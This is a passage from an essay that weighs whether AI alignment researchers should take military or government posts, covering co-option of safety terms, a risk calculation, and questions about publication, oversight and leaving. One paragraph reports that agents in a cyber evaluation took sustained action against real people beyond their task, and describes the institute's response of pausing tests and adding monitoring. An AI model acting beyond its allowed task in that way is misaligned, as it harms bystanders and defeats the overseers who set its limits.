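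The AICRAFT critic made a similar objection, arguing that a military wants alignment so that it can use more dangerous systems, and that an AI should instead have firm principles such as peace and respect for law. The organizers called this a wish rather than a technical proposal. They dismissed it too quickly, since developers already train models to refuse some requests, and the Pentagon asked for fewer refusals. The proposal could still fail because a customer can insist on a model without those principles.

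The organizers defended their own project better by arguing that anyone who opposed basic science on these grounds would have to oppose all basic alignment research. This is persuasive if the researchers can publish their results, because hospitals and civilian companies can then use them too.

#### Co-option and the meaning of "safe"

A program can also benefit from a researcher's reputation without becoming safer. Co-option means using a researcher's presence or vocabulary to make a program look safer or more legitimate than it is. In *Safety Co-Option and Compromised National Security*, Khlaaf and West (2025) argue that the language of safety has been co-opted in this way.

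Chauncey Starr, a Manhattan Project veteran who helped found modern risk analysis, proposed that nuclear power should cause at most about 100 deaths a year per million people. He thought that in a democracy, experts should calculate risks and society should decide which to accept. Engineers could then test a design against the agreed limit.

Khlaaf and West contend that AI companies and AI safety organizations have skipped this step. No public body has set a limit for military AI, so the technologists choose their own limits and justify loose ones by pointing to a race with China. The technologists also borrow terms such as "safety case" and "red-teaming" and give them weaker meanings. In engineering, a safety case is a documented argument that a system is acceptably safe for a particular use. If nobody has defined "acceptably safe", a developer can call a document a safety case even if it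 shows only that the latest model is better than the last one.

Officials can use a researcher's work to make a system sound safer than it is without anyone lying. A researcher may report that a model's failure rate fell from 9 to 8 percent, and an official may then announce that safety experts have improved the system. The model still fails 8 percent of the time, and no airline could fly an aircraft with that failure rate.

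The paper's criticism is too broad in places, because many AI safety researchers want stricter limits than governments have set. Part of its case also rests on how poorly AI performed in 2025, and models have become far more capable since. But the argument about limits doesn't depend on their capability, since a very capable system can still fail more often than the public would accept.

CNAS largely agrees with Khlaaf and West on the technical facts. Both say the military can't vouch for these models without more demanding evaluation. CNAS wants the government to pay for better research and testing while it adopts the technology with "appropriate urgency". Khlaaf and West want military AI to meet established limits first, which would exclude many current systems. An alignment researcher could do the work CNAS recommends and still insist on the limits Khlaaf and West defend, but might have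 trouble finding a military employer that accepts both.

### An illustrative calculation

Some invented numbers show how joining can either lower or raise the overall danger. Suppose that without a particular researcher, the military has a 70 percent chance of deploying a system, and that a deployed system has a 9 percent chance of causing a serious failure. The total risk is 0.70 × 0.09, or 6.3 percent. If the researcher joins, the chance of failure after deployment falls to 8 percent. Joining lowers the total risk only if the new chance of deployment, *p*, satisfies

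*p* × 0.08 < 0.063, or *p* < 0.7875.

The researcher therefore reduces the risk only if joining raises the chance of deployment to no more than about 79 percent.

| What the researcher does | Chance of deployment | Chance of failure if deployed | Total risk |
|---|---|---|---|
| Stays out | 70% | 9% | 6.3% |
| Joins, without affecting deployment | 70% | 8% | 5.6% |
| Joins, and officials become more confident | 90% | 8% | 7.2% |
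| Joins, fixes nothing, but argues successfully for caution | 60% | 9% | 5.4% |

In the last row, the researcher makes no technical improvement and still lowers the risk more than in the second row. Mora made this kind of contribution when he got Rumsfeld to withdraw the interrogation techniques instead of making them safer. But a large enough technical improvement lowers the total risk whatever the researcher's effect on deployment. Cutting the chance of failure to 5 percent, for example, would lower it even if deployment became certain.

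The calculation counts only failures, so it omits the AICRAFT critic's main worry, harm from a system that works as intended. Suppose there is also a 4 percent chance that officials would use a deployed system for something seriously unlawful, and that the two kinds of harm never occur together. The risk from staying out is then 0.70 × 0.13, or 9.1 percent, and the break-even chance of deployment falls from 79 to about 76 percent. Officials might also be more tempted to misuse a more reliable system, which would lower the break-even point further.

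It also leaves out benefits. A system that warns soldiers about civilians in a building may save lives, so people may die if it is delayed. Deployment also involves a series of decisions. The military might first use a model to summarize reports and later let it recommend targets, with each success making the next step easier. The researcher could instead spend the time testing civilian models or, like Rotblat, working on arms control.

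The numbers would be very hard to obtain. Testers would need roughly 12,000 comparable runs of each version, under conditions that resemble real use, to tell a 9 percent failure rate from an 8 percent one with reasonable confidence. No such test exists for the researcher's effect on the decision to deploy, because officials make that decision only once. More than thirty years after the JASON study, Dyson and Weinberg still could not say whether it had made nuclear war in Vietnam less likely.

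## What should an alignment researcher settle before joining?

A researcher can find out a good deal about a job before joining, but can't calculate whether joining will make the program safer. Most terms are also easier to obtain before signing, while the employer still has to persuade the researcher. In 2007, Peacock and colleagues on the AAA commission gave anthropologists advice for this stage, written for people who work in changing and often unclear conditions and can't foresee all the consequences of their work.

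Anthropologists were advised to use their association's code of ethics as a guide and to work openly, so that everyone involved knows who the researcher is, what the goals are, and who will see the information and when. Their work should harm nobody directly and, as far as possible, nobody indirectly. They should decide to whom they are mainly responsible, and for what, and tell everyone involved. They should publish as much as they can and avoid funding programs that hide the source of their money.

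### How the advice applies to alignment work

Before joining, an alignment researcher can tell a future manager, for example, that anyone entitled to a test result, including the customer, will get the true one. If the manager objects, it is useful to learn that before starting.

An alignment researcher owes openness mostly to colleagues and readers, whereas anthropologists owed it mainly to the people they interviewed. Military officials told the commission that a small but significant share of their academic consultants asked not to be identified. One academic with a security clearance joked about "trying to stay in the closet so I don't lose friends". The fear is understandable, but a researcher who reviews papers on military AI while secretly advising the Department of War has a conflict of interest hidden from editors. Even when the work is secret, the researcher should be free to say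 who pays for it.

"Do no harm" needs the most rewording. Armed forces use some systems to hurt people, so a researcher who took the rule literally could not improve any model that helps with targeting. Some researchers will accept that limit, and they should decide this before joining. Others may commit only to the narrower duties of fixing dangerous errors and refusing unlawful harm. No AI association has a code that resolves this choice for classified work, so researchers have to write down their own limits.

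#### Kinds of task

The commission sorted the work into at least four categories: policy, organizational study, cultural training and operations. For an alignment researcher, the corresponding work might be helping to write rules on when officers may rely on a model, studying how analysts use one, teaching officers how models fail, or adjusting a model for a mission under way.

The commission also said that an anthropologist could study the military as an organization, but should negotiate openness before the work began. It considered forensic work on the apparent victims of a military incursion too, where the findings might lead to prosecution of the unit responsible. An alignment researcher who reconstructs what a targeting model recommended before a disputed strike would be in a similar position.

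These categories leave out most alignment research, which is building and testing the tool itself. They also classify work by the researcher's task, which may reveal little about the effects of an AI system. A model that a researcher trained to summarize reports can later rank targets without further work by that researcher. Alignment researchers should therefore classify a post by both their own task and how the military will use the system.

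#### Danger, secrecy and reach

The commission's rule of thumb is that the risk of an ethical violation rises with the danger to the people studied and with the level of secrecy. For alignment work, the relevant danger is to the people on whom the military uses the system. The number of people a system reaches should count too, because a chatbot for 3 million personnel could do widespread harm without any secrecy. Some secret work may endanger nobody, such as a test of whether a model understands nerve agents.

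It also matters whom the work is hidden from. The commission imagined an anthropologist who helps special forces take medical supplies to a remote Afghan town but may not publish anything about it. The townspeople know about the work, so it is hidden only from other scholars. In a table, commission member Kerry Fosher identifies a much worse combination, which is fieldwork done for a national security body to help the United States harm or destabilize a group, with the sponsor concealed from both the people studied and other scholars.

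### Questions for the employer

#### What is the system for, and who will say if that changes?

Contracts can expand after they are signed, and company rules can change. The Intercept found that later versions of the Pentagon's 2025 prototype agreements added items for the companies to deliver, and the government blacked out the descriptions. OpenAI's terms of service banned "military and warfare" uses until early 2024, so someone who joined in 2023 because of that ban could have been asked three years later to support a combatant command.

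The researcher should ask for written lists of expected and excluded uses, notice before either list changes, and the right to move to other work.

#### Can the researcher stop a deployment, or only advise?

Many testing jobs carry no power over a model's release. The UK's AI Safety Institute (2024), now called the AI Security Institute, said that it was not a regulator and was "ultimately not responsible for release decisions". That arrangement is acceptable, but the job would not suit someone who joined to block dangerous models.

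The AI Security Institute can stop its own work, however, and has done so. *Building a more secure environment for evaluating dangerous capabilities* (2026) describes a test of hacking skills in which the institute's AI agents took sustained action against real people, beyond what their task allowed. The institute published a report on the incident in August and paused its riskiest cyber evaluations. It then tightened limits on the agents' internet access, began monitoring tests as they ran, and reassessed how it designed them. By October 1 it could resume most of its testing.

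A candidate can ask when someone in the same post last delayed something and what happened next. A real example is better evidence than a manager's assurance that everyone takes safety seriously.

#### Who sees a negative finding, and who can change it?

An evaluator's main job is to produce accurate findings, but an agency can remove the rules that protect them. Wang (2026) found in *Trump officials cut political interference ban after unusual Census Bureau report* that the Commerce Department had deleted a ban on political interference from its scientific integrity policy. The Census Bureau, part of that department, had just issued a report tied to a think tank aligned with the president. CAISI, the US testing center for AI models, is also in the department. The deletion gives the center's critics more reason to worry, though it doesn't show that anyone has altered an AI evaluation.

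A candidate should ask which integrity policy now applies, who receives the first draft of a report, and whether the original stays on file after a superior edits it. An employer gives up little by letting researchers attach a dissent or take their names off an altered report, so a refusal would be a strong reason to decline the post.

#### What may the researcher publish, and who decides by when?

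Secrecy law limits what researchers can publish, but practice varies a lot within those limits. One anthropologist who worked closely with the US military told the commission that the sponsor owned the research and decided where to publish it. The same person freely published articles written in their own time. Government employees may not use official time or equipment for personal work, so most military colleges assumed that their teachers wrote all their publications at home.

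Informal tolerance like this can end without warning. Hsiao (2026) relayed a report in June that officials had ordered the US testing center to stop publishing on the capabilities of leading models (*Trump administration reportedly halts public AI capability reports amid national security push*). Someone who joined in 2025, when the center was still publishing detailed evaluations, might reasonably have expected to do the same. The employer should therefore put the publication terms in writing, including who approves papers and by what deadline, and ideally let researchers publish unclassified work if nobody answers in time.

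#### Which outsiders may the researcher talk to?

A researcher should ask for a list of the people and organizations they may talk to, the subjects they may discuss, and the channels they should use. After OpenAI's dispute with three dismissed safety researchers over how they had handled information, nobody should rely on a general understanding that contact with evaluators is part of the job. The list should include a lawyer, because a researcher in trouble will need one quickly and may not be allowed to explain the problem to a lawyer who hasn't been approved.

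#### Will anyone cite the researcher as proof of safety?

OpenAI answered public questions about autonomous weapons and mass surveillance by listing its technical, contractual and legal safeguards. In both answers, it added that it would have its own personnel in the loop "for additional assurance". This made the researchers' presence part of the company's argument, although the public didn't know what the researchers could do.

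Even a small project like AICRAFT, the DARPA-funded research sprint, might help its organizers argue for more government spending on alignment if its pilot succeeds.

Researchers can ask to approve any public use of their names or roles, and to correct misleading claims. They can also open every report with a disclaimer like that of the AI Safety Institute, which wrote that its tests were not comprehensive and that it did not aim to call any system "safe". This would make it harder for an official to cite the report as certification that a system is safe.

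#### What happens to clearance, pay and the right to speak on leaving?

Secrecy duties continue after the job ends, but a clearance is of little use without a new employer to sponsor it. Private agreements can add further restrictions. In May 2024 Vox reported that, under OpenAI's exit papers, departing employees could lose equity they had already earned unless they promised not to criticize the company. OpenAI dropped the terms after the report. A candidate can ask to see the exit papers along with the job offer.

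Money affects researchers' independence long before they leave a job. The commission pointed out that a consultant who lives entirely on fees depends on the same clients for the next contract, unlike one with an academic salary. Researchers who want to be able to resign should work out how many months they could live without the salary.

### Three posts compared

The table applies these questions to AICRAFT, a cleared evaluator in a government institute, and a cleared OpenAI researcher who supports the classified deployment. The evaluator's column combines what the US and British testing bodies have disclosed. "Not public" means that published documents do not give the answer.

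| Question | Unclassified research sprint | Cleared government evaluator | Cleared company researcher |
|---|---|---|---|
| Use of the work | Basic science; no particular system | Tests for dangerous abilities; US standard for "covered" models is classified | "All lawful purposes", within stated limits; list of missions not public |
| Power to stop | Can drop the project; there is no deployment to stop | UK institute does not decide releases; an individual's power to halt a test is not public | Company controls safeguards and can end the contract; researcher's own power not public |
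| Negative findings | Researcher receives a report; right to correct it not public | Critics fear changes in the US; right to dissent not public | Reporting line not public |
| Publication | Subcontract terms not public | UK publishes selected results; US center has stopped; individual terms not public | Not public |
| Outside contacts | Not public | Official watchdogs; other contacts not public | Official watchdogs; rules on outside evaluators not public |
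| Use as assurance | Pilots may support a case for more funding; rules on names not public | UK institute does not call systems "safe"; rules on names not public | Company cites its staff as "additional assurance" |
| Leaving | Keeps any main job; limits on speech not public | Secrecy duties continue; other exit terms not public | Secrecy duties continue; severance terms for this post not public |

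The gaps in the sprint's column are the easiest to fill, because an applicant can read the subcontract before signing. The important term is publication, because a participant who can't publish has given a good idea to a single customer for $1,000 rather than done a short piece of ordinary research for an unusual funder. A participant might also want to know who decides whether to expand the program. When someone asked the organizers, they said only that they evaluated the proposals themselves.

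Control over findings matters most for the evaluator, and the wider system offers little help. The Federation of American Scientists' *Towards Evidence-Based Frontier AI Safety* (2026) criticizes the June 2026 executive order for letting the director of the National Security Agency both set the classified standard for advanced hacking ability and decide which models meet it. Nobody outside the agency has the authority to catch a mistake, so an evaluator who thinks the standard is wrong would have to take the complaint to the office that wrote it.

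Company researchers have the most influence over a working system but can learn the least from public sources before joining. The contract's redacted "System Oversight" section might name someone who can stop a particular use of the system. None of the xAI or Google documents The Intercept had received by September contained such a section, but it was still waiting for those companies' classified-network contracts.

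A candidate may be unable to read the relevant terms before getting a clearance. One solution is a trial period. The researcher accepts the post, reads the classified terms, and may return to unclassified work within, say, 60 days without giving a reason or losing pay. This lets the researcher read the terms before committing to them, without the company having to reveal a secret to an outsider.

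### What one person, an employer and the law can change

An individual researcher can usually negotiate the job description, which subjects to avoid, how their name is used, and a way to return to other work. An anthropologist in the commission's interviews was happy to teach soldiers about the principles of Islam but wary of intelligence work, where information about individuals could help someone harm them. Most managers can accommodate a preference like that if they hear about it early.

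The US Intergovernmental Personnel Act lets a university or nonprofit lend a researcher to a federal agency for up to two years, with a possible extension of two more. The parties set out the duties and pay in a written agreement. If the university also promises in writing to keep the old job open, the researcher can leave the agency without becoming unemployed, which makes it easier to object.

Usually only the employer has the bargaining power to limit what the customer may do. OpenAI says it got the Pentagon to remove draft wording that called for "minimal refusal rates". According to Biddle, the draft defined "OpenAI Mission Models" as models designed for national security that rarely refused. The later agreement for classified networks has a section with the same heading, but the government blacked out the text, so outsiders can't see what replaced the definition. An employee could ask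 to read the section, alone or with colleagues.

Employers also compete, and a customer can choose whichever company sets the fewest conditions. OpenAI says it asked the Department to offer every AI lab the same terms. If all the labs insisted on the same protections, none would lose work by doing so. Employees can push for this inside their own companies, but the Department doesn't have to agree, and its break with Anthropic shows how much a company can lose by insisting.

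Only law can settle some matters, such as an evaluator's independence from the officials above them. A department can delete its own promise of scientific independence, as Commerce did, but it can't repeal a statute. Even a formal agreement may not get the government to release information. In September 2026 the administration reached an agreement with the nonprofit Protect Democracy Project, which had sued for records on the AI testing framework. The administration then declined to hand over key documents, according to The Information's *Trump Administration Refuses to Release Information on AI Testing Framework*.

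The Federation of American Scientists wants federally funded research centers, such as MIT Lincoln Laboratory, to independently assess the government's standards for AI models. These centers already have secure facilities and don't depend on money from AI developers. Cleared agencies would still make the final decision. The proposal would give evaluators someone competent to appeal to. But the Defense Department sponsors many of these centers, so they would be more independent of the companies than of the military. A law that let them report disagreements to Congress would help reduce their dependence on the military.

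### Are such conditions realistic in government?

An experienced official might find this list naive. The government can't run an agency if every new employee negotiates a personal veto. Pay scales are largely fixed, everyone signs the same secrecy agreement, and a candidate who asks too many questions about leaving may look unreliable. The official could add that elected leaders, not researchers, should decide how to use a weapon. People who insist on conditions won't join, and less careful people will take the jobs.

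Nobody is likely to get a different secrecy agreement, and a junior evaluator should not expect to overrule a minister. But most of the questions a candidate should raise are requests for information, which an employer can provide without giving up any authority. If a manager can't say who is allowed to edit a safety report, that reveals a problem whether or not the candidate joins.

Scientists have also negotiated real conditions for joining a program, even in wartime. In early 1943 the Army planned to run the Los Alamos laboratory, where scientists would design the atomic bomb, as a military post and make the scientists officers. Robert Oppenheimer, its director, had agreed. The physicists Isidor Rabi and Robert Bacher objected, partly because good research depends on junior people being free to contradict senior ones. The Army gave way, the University of California operated the laboratory,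 and the scientists remained civilians. Bacher's letter accepting a post there would also serve as his resignation if the laboratory ever became a military one.

Peacock and colleagues wrote that many anthropologists in restricted settings, including classified ones, were able to publish their findings. Their evidence is limited because they found their interviewees mainly through a mailing list and personal contacts, fewer than half of the interviewees held a clearance, and most of those doing active research studied the institutions that employed them. An agency may release a study of military families and still suppress an evaluation that embarrasses it. The scientists of JASON, whose university jobs let them turn down research topics, are a closer comparison for alignment researchers.

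In each of these cases the scientists had skills that were hard to replace or an income elsewhere. The terms they obtained covered how they worked, such as their civilian status, their subjects or their publications. Bacher could not realistically have made his acceptance depend on where the United States dropped the bomb. An alignment researcher today can probably get a written job description, a named decision-maker and a way out, but is much less likely to get a say over missions. Anyone whose conscience depends on how the military uses the system should decide whether to join on the assumption that they will have no say in its use.

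Bacher's letter is still worth copying. Before he had a project, colleagues and a reputation to lose, he wrote down what would make him leave, and he gave the letter to the person who most needed him to stay. An alignment researcher could do the same with one dated sentence, such as "I will leave this project if anyone uses the model to select targets without telling me".
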